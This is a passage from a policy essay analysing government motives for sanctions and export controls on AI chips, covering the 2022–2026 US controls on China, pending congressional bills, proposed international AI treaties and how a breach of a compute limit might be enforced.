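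Pressure from voters probably affects resolute leaders too. If it raises the rate at which they impose sanctions from 90 to 99 percent while irresolute leaders stay at 80 percent, a sanction lifts belief in the sender's resolve only to 55 percent, but a failure to act cuts it to 5 percent. This difference may help explain why Peterson found stronger evidence that later targets respond to threats the United States dropped than to sanctions it imposed.

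But a government planning an offence wants to know whether the sender will punish it, and may not care why. With the original figures, it would put the chance of punishment at 60 percent before seeing any sanction. A sanction that voters had not demanded would raise this to 75 percent, but one they had demanded would raise it only to 62 percent if they were unlikely to care about the next offence. If they were sure to be just as angry next time, the chance would be 85 percent with or without the earlier sanction, so the voters would deter the offence and the sanction would add almost nothing.

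Popular support also makes a leader less likely to give up. Drezner points out that bargaining theories disagree about whether a united public helps the sender for this reason or whether some opposition at home helps by making the sender's resolve more convincing. He suggests that the two effects may often cancel out, which would explain why domestic politics looks unimportant when researchers average over many cases.

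Carter's grain embargo was good evidence of his own resolve because farmers opposed it and he risked losing their votes. It was much weaker evidence of what the United States would do, because it lacked lasting support and those farmers could help elect a president who had promised to lift it.

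## What export controls on AI chips show about motives

Like American farmers who lost sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, American chipmakers have been losing sales to China since 2022, because the United States restricts which AI chips they may sell there. These export controls are the closest existing case of costly economic restrictions over AI. They look less like punishment than like denial, an attempt to keep the chips out of China whatever its government does.

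### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the limits, and a year later the government lowered the limits. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the 2023 rules as closing loopholes and restricting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration extended the licensing requirement worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

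The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. It decided not to enforce the worldwide rule, though supplying the foreign units of Chinese companies still requires a licence (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rules. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

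In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed officials to consider licensing sales to China of a much better chip, Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would judge each application for the H200 and similar chips individually. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order, and that China would get at most half as many of the chips as American customers had bought. Officials would still presume refusal for more advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump also announced a narrow 25 percent tariff on advanced AI chips.

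The latest change tightens the controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting chips that the controls stopped them from buying. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

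China has retaliated mainly through raw materials. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, China banned the sale of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 during a trade truce. When senators moved to add three more chip measures to the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

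### Who paid

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter ending in April 2025 for H20 chips and materials that it could no longer sell to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. But it has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

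When American customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them the ones China would have bought. A ban on the best chips may therefore cost Nvidia much less than the size of the Chinese market suggests, as long as demand elsewhere exceeds supply. If that demand fell, the same ban would cost far more. Nvidia couldn't redirect the H20 in this way, because it was made for China and few others wanted it, so the company had to take a charge.

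The loss to the country as a whole is small. Even $50 billion a year in lost sales, about five times Nvidia's annualized sales in China in its latest quarter, would be less than 0.2 percent of American national income. The government would also lose its 25 percent share of any sales it blocked. The tracking required by one bill in Congress would cost the federal government only about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, excluding what companies would spend, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

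Much of the cost falls on foreigners. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. One of the bills would also restrict sales by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

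The controls therefore cost a few companies a lot of money, while most American voters notice nothing. A president has little reason to fear voters' anger over the cost, unlike the German government when it considered an embargo on Russian gas. The resistance comes from companies that can spend heavily on lobbying.

### Who pushed and who resisted

The Trump administration has argued that selling chips to China is better for American security and business than leaving the market to Chinese rivals. Lawfare describes this as a break with years of bipartisan agreement that the United States should keep the best chips from China. Supporters also argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). But the administration was divided. Early in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged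 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report relayed in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

Most of the pressure to tighten the controls has come from Congress. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to keep hostile armed forces from getting AI with military uses and to let Congress oversee chip sales as it oversees arms sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). The bill's first supporters included the chairmen of the House committees on intelligence and on competition with China, the Foreign Affairs Committee reported after approving it.

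In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which need those chips for their own data centres, had supported the bill. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied again in 2026 to remove or soften the new measures, as Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

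| Bill | What it would do | Votes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over China | Only as part of the 2025 defence bill | Dropped in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | 42–2 in a House committee | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
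| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for chips sent abroad | 42–0 in a House committee | Same |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls | Approved by a House committee | Same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Require licences for renting chips remotely | 369–22 in the full House | The November rule covers much of the same ground |

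The 369–22 vote comes from Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and the 42–0 vote from the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*.

None of the bills was law by early December. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last key legislator to agree to include the three chip measures, according to Faisal. The same day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an AI safety campaign group, who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent.

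Negotiation, and perhaps lobbying, has already weakened these controls. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July that the Blackwell ban had been shortened from two years to 18 months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would only require them to get American permission.

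The companies' public objections were not always reliable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require many of its foreign cloud customers to use its tracking software. Tracking probably costs Nvidia much less than losing the right to sell in Southeast Asia would.

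### Why denial fits

The controls set no conditions that China could meet to get the chips. A sender that wanted to change China's policy on Taiwan or human rights would state such conditions. American officials instead say what they want the controls to prevent. The November rule's stated aim, for example, is to make it harder for companies based in hostile countries to train advanced AI models with American chips.

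Denial also doesn't depend on an audience. A control that keeps chips from a Chinese company has worked, even if no voter has heard of it and no foreign government draws a lesson from it.

The controls also cover where chips end up, which matters more for denying them to China than for condemning China. A government that only wanted to avoid complicity would stop its own companies from selling to China, but would not mind if China bought Dutch chipmaking machines or rented chips in Malaysia. The United States has tried to stop both. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized the three bills as keeping chips from China, keeping chipmaking machines from China, and tagging every chip that leaves the United States.

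The relaxation of January 2026 is harder to explain as denial, because it let China buy good chips. Officials could answer that they only wanted to keep China behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing power would not exceed America's, and the limit of one chip for China to every two for American customers is consistent with this. But the 25 percent tariff has nothing to do with that aim. Revenue for Nvidia and the Treasury is a better explanation than denial for the decision to allow sales, though denial does explain the limits on what China could buy.

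Weak enforcement also counts against denial as a motive. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, or around a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so many of the missing servers must have gone through other countries. Some were ordinary, unrestricted servers, but prices of around $400,000 each suggest that many contained AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

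A government that cared only about denying China access to advanced chips would probably have acted sooner. It would also have stopped Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues say is still legal. Most likely, officials wanted to deny China access but disagreed about how much of Nvidia's business to give up to do it.

### Whether denial works

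Sanctions are usually judged by whether the target changes its policy, and by that test the chip controls have failed, because China has not given up its ambitions in AI. A sender that wants to deny China computing power should instead measure how much less of it China has than it would have had without the controls, much as Pape judged the blockade of Germany by its effect on the war effort.

The payoff from denial can be written, again in simplified form, as

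V × (Q₀ − Q₁) − S

where Q₀ is the computing power the target would have without the controls, Q₁ is what it has with them, V is the value to the sender of each unit denied, and S is the sender's cost. Q₁ includes chips that the target smuggles, rents or makes for itself.

Suppose China would buy 6 gigawatts of American chips if it could. Under the controls it smuggles 1.5 gigawatts, and its own chipmakers produce an extra 1.5 because they no longer face American competition. The controls then deny it 3 gigawatts. If each gigawatt denied is worth 2 to the United States and the controls cost 4, the payoff is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. But if Chinese chipmakers produce an extra 3 gigawatts, the controls deny China only 1.5 and the payoff falls to −1.

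| Extra chips China makes for itself | Smuggled chips | Net denial | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 3 GW | +2 |
| 1.5 GW | 0 | 4.5 GW | +5 |
| 3 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW | −1 |
| 3 GW | 0 | 3 GW | +2 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. In arguing for H200 sales, the administration assumes that controls help Chinese chipmakers grow. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent that growth by keeping chipmaking machines from them too, and the Chip Security Act is meant to reduce smuggling.

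Nobody can observe how many chips China would have had without the controls. Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, cites data suggesting that the gap in computing power between the two countries has widened. But American companies were also spending heavily on data centres at the time, so the gap might have widened anyway. The controls have probably denied China a great deal of computing power, since customers rarely pay smugglers for something they can easily buy or make. Whether the controls were worthwhile depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers catch up.

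If a government aims to deny the target a technology, it can rationally keep up a costly restriction for years without winning any concession. That largely explains chip controls, but not costly sanctions that deny the target little, such as Carter's grain embargo.

### How the other motives compare

The legislative motive explains some of the recent changes but not the start of the controls. Presidents imposed every major restriction between 2022 and 2026 by regulation, without being forced to by Congress. Congress has pushed hardest since the administration began approving sales. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. Vetoing that bill would hurt a president far more than issuing a waiver, so Congress can use it to force through a measure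 he would otherwise reject. Obama faced the same problem with the Iran sanctions of 2011.

Tama found that Congress is usually reluctant to approve sanctions on major customers, and China is one of the biggest. But Nvidia can't sell Blackwell chips to China anyway, so the new ban would mainly take away sales it might have won later. Many legislators also want to deny China the chips for its own sake, which explains why so many members voted for the ban. The legislative motive explains why a president may have to accept it.

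The wish to win votes at home explains the timing of the controls better than their content. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of his relationship with a Chinese business associate whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Legislators and campaigners said the news made new laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The Commerce Department announced its data-centre rule within days of the resignation. Officials can hardly have written the rule's 132 pages in that time, but the scandal may have persuaded them to publish it.

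The House committee had voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, long before the scandal. Mast said then that the bill would keep chips from "Chinese commie spies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*. He was clearly speaking to voters as well as colleagues, and his words express contempt. But the bill restricts particular chips by their performance, and that would be an odd way to express anger or condemnation.

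Reputation explains the controls least well. They did not follow a threat that China had defied, so other governments learned little about whether the United States carries out its threats. They may even have learned that it will relax a security measure for a share of the revenue. Reputation matters more with smugglers. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms, and punishing them may frighten other companies. But those companies would fear losing their supplies, whatever they believe about how Washington treats governments.

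### China as a sender

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

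A sender therefore doesn't have to be a democracy, as Russia's sanctions on its neighbours had already shown. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and its legislature doesn't force laws on them. They may still care what citizens think, but pressure from voters or the legislature can't be the main reason for the proposal. The aim of denying technology to other countries explains the proposal better, especially its exemption for public technology, since a government can't deny others what they already have. The proposal could also be a bargaining tool or a reply to the American bills, and the exemption doesn't rule out either.

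### No agreement to break

China had not promised the United States that it would do without advanced chips, so the controls do not punish a broken promise. They can show how much business the American government will give up to keep a technology from a rival, but not whether it would give up as much to punish a rival for breaking an agreement, or whether it would restore sales once the rival complied.

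Denial and punishment can conflict, because a government can threaten to withdraw only what it still supplies. The United States could threaten to stop selling H200s to China if it sold 500,000 a year, but not if it sold none.

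## Which motive would drive enforcement of an AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how powerful an AI model a country may train, so no government has had to decide whether to punish another for exceeding such a limit. Any account of what governments would do is inference, though some of it rests on good evidence about sanctions, arms control and public opinion.

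### What governments have signed

The nearest thing to an agreement is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that the French president's office published on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments as signatories. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list includes the United States or China.

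The signatories of the Paris Call promise to develop common ways of testing advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. The companies also promise to be able to shut down their models. The declaration sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promises, and says only that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

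Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" under which people could always step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts could check their work. The announcement mentions no penalties either. It also sets no measurable limit, so governments could argue for years about whether anyone had broken the compact.

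### What researchers propose

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards AI much more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train any model. That limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many by the paper's estimate.

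An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would rule on violations. It could order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, countries would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans.

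The draft covers when to use force in much more detail than it covers sanctions. It doesn't specify which goods the sanctions would cover or who would bear the cost. Inspecting a suspicious site also requires the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres.

Some proposed penalties would cost the sender much less than a trade embargo. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking licences that chips would need to run, or making the chips switch themselves off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses keeping AI systems that break the rules out of members' markets, as the European Union already does. It also cites research finding that treaties work better when they contain enforcement mechanisms and concern trade or finance.

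Researchers have studied how to detect violations of AI agreements more than how to respond to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves enforcement out of its scope, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the response to violations as an open question that the American government is best suited to answer.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that strong enforcement may be unnecessary, because leaders who understood that a race to build superhuman AI would be dangerous for everyone would not want to cheat. That may be true of most leaders. But a government that has already cheated either disagrees about the danger or thinks it can win the race, and the other governments still have to decide how to respond.

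Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO members and China in which no party can switch off another's chips. The main reason to comply would then be that a violation would damage the violator's reputation for keeping promises. The reputation motive for sanctions concerns the sender's reputation for punishing. The two are connected because a bad name hurts a violator only if other countries are willing to treat it worse.

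### Why governments may not act on a proven breach

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the government's arms control agency, raised this problem in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?* He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a country unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

The penalty needed to remove the profit from cheating depends heavily on how often other countries act on the breaches they detect. Suppose that breaking an agreement is worth 30 to a country and that inspectors would catch it 80 percent of the time. If the others always made it give up the gain once caught, its expected profit from cheating would be 0.2 × 30 = 6, and an additional penalty of 7.5 would cancel that, because 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. If they acted on only half of the breaches they detected, the country would keep its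 gain 60 percent of the time, and the penalty would have to be 45, six times as large, even though detection had not changed.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts several reasons Iklé gave to expect a weak response to a violation. The injured country may have other policies that seem "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". People around the world soon forget the violation. The violator can also exploit the weaknesses of the international organisation meant to deal with it.

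Iklé also doubted that restoring the military balance, for instance by resuming one's own nuclear tests, would be enough to deter cheating. A cheat who expects nothing worse will reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter him, the injured country must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

Restoring the balance would be much more tempting in AI than it was in Cold War arms control. The injured country would do it by letting its own companies train larger models, which many of them would be eager to do. Cold War governments had strong political reasons to keep a treaty they had spent years negotiating, which is why a declassified paper from the years of détente, released by the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, called ending a treaty "an almost empty threat". Leaving an AI agreement could please a powerful industry that sanctions would hurt. The main alternative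 to a sanction that hurts the sender may therefore be to drop the limit rather than to do nothing. This is inference, but it makes enforcement look harder for AI than for nuclear tests.

The threat to drop the limit could itself deter some countries, because a violator would lose its advantage if everyone else started training larger models too. The threat would work only on countries that prefer a limit on everyone to a race.

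Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts found that governments had many more tools for dealing with violators but had rarely restored compliance, except where a regime had changed. Countries took little interest in violations that didn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little about North Korea, and East Asian members did little about Iraq. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, examines those two cases along with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and an illegal Soviet radar. Nobody disputes these violations, but they continued for years.

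Sanctions sometimes helped. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with moving North Korea towards a deal in the 1990s. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues concede that later sanctions did not stop its programme.

### A breach by an important supplier

Suppose 20 countries have agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of them makes half the world's supply of a memory component that every advanced AI chip needs. It trains a model with ten times the permitted amount, and inspectors publish the proof. The democratic government of another member country considers banning imports of the component. That country's manufacturers would need two years to fill the gap. Until then, AI chips would cost a third more and the country's AI companies would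 build fewer data centres.

All these details are invented. The country that broke the limit is the target, and the government considering the ban is the sender.

#### Deterring the next breach

A lower limit on computation gives the sender more potential offenders to deter, although each of their breaches would probably do less harm. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations. They would cost about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for 16 chips. Few countries could commit a breach on that scale, so the reputation motive looks weak under such a limit. Under the much lower limit in the draft treaty, 1,000 chips costing about $31 million could break the rules in a month, and dozens of countries could afford that.

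If there are two potential offenders, the sanction lowers each one's chance of offending by 5 percentage points, and the sender loses 20 from each offence, then the reputation is worth only 2 by the formula, which is less than the shortfall of 5.8 in the opening example. The reputation could also discourage breaches of other agreements. If ten other countries were tempted to commit breaches that the sender minds just as much, the sanction would have to deter each of them 38 percent as strongly as it deters AI offenders to make up the difference. The evidence on military disputes makes that doubtful, since yielding over one kind of issue did much less to invite challenges over other kinds than over the same kind.

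A breach could also be extremely dangerous, and the greater the danger, the more reason the sender has to reverse it as well as to deter the next breach. The table uses the costs from the opening example and assumes that sanctions have a 10 percent chance of reversing the breach and that reversal would remove the whole loss.

| Loss from each breach | Expected gain from reversing this one | Value of deterring later ones | Costs | Total |
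|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 7.8 | −3.8 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 7.8 | +8.2 |

In the bottom row, the sanction is worth imposing even if no other country is watching. Reputation changes the decision only when the loss is between 39 and 78.

Reputation becomes more important if the breach can't be reversed. A country that promises to delete a trained model can easily keep a hidden copy. If the sender has no hope of undoing the harm, the case for sanctions depends entirely on deterring later breaches. With these numbers, the loss from each later breach would have to reach 78 to justify the sanctions.

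Writing penalties into the agreement would strengthen the reputation motive. Kleinberg's and Peterson's results suggest that a sender damages its reputation most when it drops a threat, and by agreeing to specific penalties, every member threatens in advance to impose them.

#### Worried voters

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Finke notes that most other countries have little such data.

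Neither result shows how much people would pay to enforce a limit. Musgrave found that Americans would accept no economic cost for sanctioning China over Taiwan, so people who worry about a threat may not be willing to pay to counter it. Voters also react to offences they hear about and understand, and a training run that exceeds a set number of operations has no visible victims. They would probably care much more if the model had already been used in an attack.

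The cost to the sender is unusual here, though, because people who think AI is moving too fast might welcome slower growth in their own country's AI industry, even though it is a loss to the economy. They would still dislike higher computer prices and a fall in the value of their pensions, and some would worry about falling behind a country that cheats. Researchers could test this by asking people about a sanction that slows AI at home and about one that costs the economy the same amount through higher prices. Without such evidence, the polls give a leader some reason to announce a penalty but little assurance that voters will tolerate an expensive one.

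#### Legislators and the chip industry

A legislature would probably demand action and then hear objections from the companies that would lose money. In 1998, Congress exempted wheat from the sanctions on Pakistan within weeks, and chip companies have had some success in softening export controls. In the invented case, the companies building data centres would ask for an exemption. They are the main buyers of the component, so exempting them would leave little of the ban.

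However, an import ban would benefit the sender's own memory manufacturers by raising prices. They could ally with people who want to punish the breach, as Kaempfer and Lowenberg's theory predicts. Their support might keep the ban in place long after the target had complied.

Legislators could avoid most of this conflict by banning the target's AI services instead of its components. Domestic AI companies would face one less competitor, and data-centre companies could still buy memory. The legislative motive is most likely to produce this kind of ban, though it would do little harm to a country that earns its money from hardware.

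#### Condemning the breach

A government that only wanted to condemn the breach would not need to raise the price of chips. It could recall its ambassador, refuse visas to the heads of the laboratory and keep the country out of the next AI summit. These measures are all visible and do the sender little harm. Some of the milder measures in Scher and colleagues' draft would serve the same purpose.

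Retribution could justify a penalty that hurts the sender more, but people usually want it when somebody has suffered. In the Zurich experiment, players spent less on secretly punishing a cheat when the victim was someone else. A breach of a training limit might have no identifiable victim. If the resulting model later caused deaths, the desire for retribution could quickly become much stronger.

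The wish to avoid complicity would matter if the sender's own companies had rented out the data centre or supplied its software. A government could then cut off that help even if the target could find it elsewhere.

#### Limiting what the target can do

The denial motive fits the danger best, since the sender's main worry is what the target will do with the model. It also motivated the American chip controls, the costliest restrictions on AI so far. But it is a poor reason for the proposed import ban. If the target sells less memory abroad, it has more for its own data centres. A sender that wanted to limit the target's computing power would stop exporting chip designs, software and manufacturing machines to it.

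An export ban would come too late to prevent the training run, but running a model for many users and training the next one also take large numbers of chips. The target could retaliate by withholding its own components, causing the shortage the sender had hoped to avoid.

Together, these motives suggest that a government would restrict exports of whatever the target can't make for itself, and ban the target's AI services as a measure the public can see. A broad ban on imports from an important supplier seems unlikely unless leaders consider the breach very dangerous. None of this has been observed, and a single frightening incident could change how leaders and voters judge the costs.

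### How the motives change with the case

The hypothetical breach was flagrant, the evidence was public, the violator was powerful and the sender was a democracy. The table shows what would probably happen if one of these conditions changed.

| Change | Motives that fade | Motives that survive or strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| The breach is technical | Home-voter, expressive, denial | Reputation, if the sender wants to appear strict |
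| The evidence is secret | Home-voter, legislative, expressive | Denial |
| The violator is weak | Reputation | Home-voter, legislative, expressive |
| The sender is authoritarian | Home-voter, legislative | Denial, reputation |

#### Flagrant or technical

One way to judge the size of a breach is by how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run 10 percent over the limit gains about a month, since 3 to the power of 1/12 is roughly 1.1. A run at ten times the limit gains about two years.

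Hardly any voter would care about the 10 percent, and the sender would have little to deny or condemn. A sender might still punish the breach to show that it enforces limits as written. But a heavy penalty for a small breach would give officials a reason to deny that it had happened, just as the threat of automatic sanctions tempted American officials to fudge their reports on the drug trade.

#### Public or secret evidence

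Iklé thought that the evidence must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how hard this became. Many American allies didn't believe the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in the punishment.

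If the proof of a breach came from a spy inside a laboratory, the sender might be unable to publish it. Voters and most legislators would then have nothing to react to. A government could still tighten export controls without announcing why, so the denial motive would remain. The reputation motive would remain only among governments that had seen the evidence.

A sender may also have a reason to withhold evidence it could publish. Other members that learn of one breach may conclude that everybody is cheating and start preparing to do the same. A private threat avoids this risk and gives the target a chance to back down without embarrassment. But if the target refuses, the sender has to publish the evidence or drop the threat. Other governments also can't learn from a threat they never heard about.

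#### Weak or powerful violator

Punishing a small country that buys all its chips abroad does little harm to the governments that do it, and almost any motive could lead them to. Such a punishment would therefore prove little to a major chip supplier, which could see 19 countries embargo a poor one and still expect them to hesitate in its own case. The best evidence that they would punish a major supplier would be a penalty on another one.

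A powerful violator can also obstruct the institution meant to punish it. Under the draft treaty, the two countries best able to train a dangerous model would run the Executive Council, and China and the United States can both veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

#### Democratic or authoritarian sender

Authoritarian leaders face less pressure from voters and legislators to impose or lift sanctions. They may find it easier to ignore companies that lose money, though many of these companies have connections in government. Russia's pressure on its neighbours and China's proposed export controls are only a rough guide to this case, because neither involved enforcing an agreement. If China were the sender, the denial and reputation motives would probably matter most. Foreign governments would also find its decisions harder to predict, because they couldn't follow the debate in the press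 or legislature.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Automatic penalties can make enforcement of an agreement depend less on anyone's motives. The best precedent is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2025.

The Security Council had agreed to lift those sanctions in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. The Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so one permanent member can protect a violator. Under Resolution 2231, however, if a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran could not rely on a single ally to block the sanctions.

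Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and a week later a proposal by China and Russia to delay the sanctions by six months also got four. The sanctions returned that weekend, although two permanent members opposed them. This is direct evidence that a well-designed trigger can work even when the Security Council is divided.

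The trigger wasn't automatic, though. Iran exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, a year after the United States abandoned the deal, but the European governments waited six years to make their complaint. They even offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks and let inspectors do their work. Their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which probably explains the timing better than anything Iran did that summer.

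Years of American sanctions had already reduced European trade with Iran to very little, so the snapback did not test whether governments will accept serious losses. China and Russia refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so the snapback created a legal duty but did not make Iran's most important trading partners carry it out. In the invented AI case, an automatic ban would similarly depend on each member to stop its own companies from buying the component.

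### What this implies for the design of an agreement

#### Automatic penalties

The Iranian case suggests that punishment should be the default, with a vote needed to stop it. An AI agreement could also let a finding by its inspectors start the countdown to punishment, so that no government has to complain first. The countdown would need to be shorter than in the Iranian case. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a major data centre so far took about four months, so a month's delay would matter. Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

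An automatic penalty reveals little about a leader's resolve, but that hardly matters if the rules make punishment nearly certain.

The penalties should probably rise with the size of the breach, starting with extra inspections for a training run slightly over the limit. Legislatures could still repeal them, as Congress did for wheat, so penalties that initially spare the most powerful industries may last longer than ones that look tougher.

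#### Waivers

A government facing heavy losses is more likely to abandon an agreement that has no waiver. But if the waiver is easy to use, leaders will use it whenever imposing the sanction would hurt them more than waiving it, and the agreement will fail in the cases that matter most.

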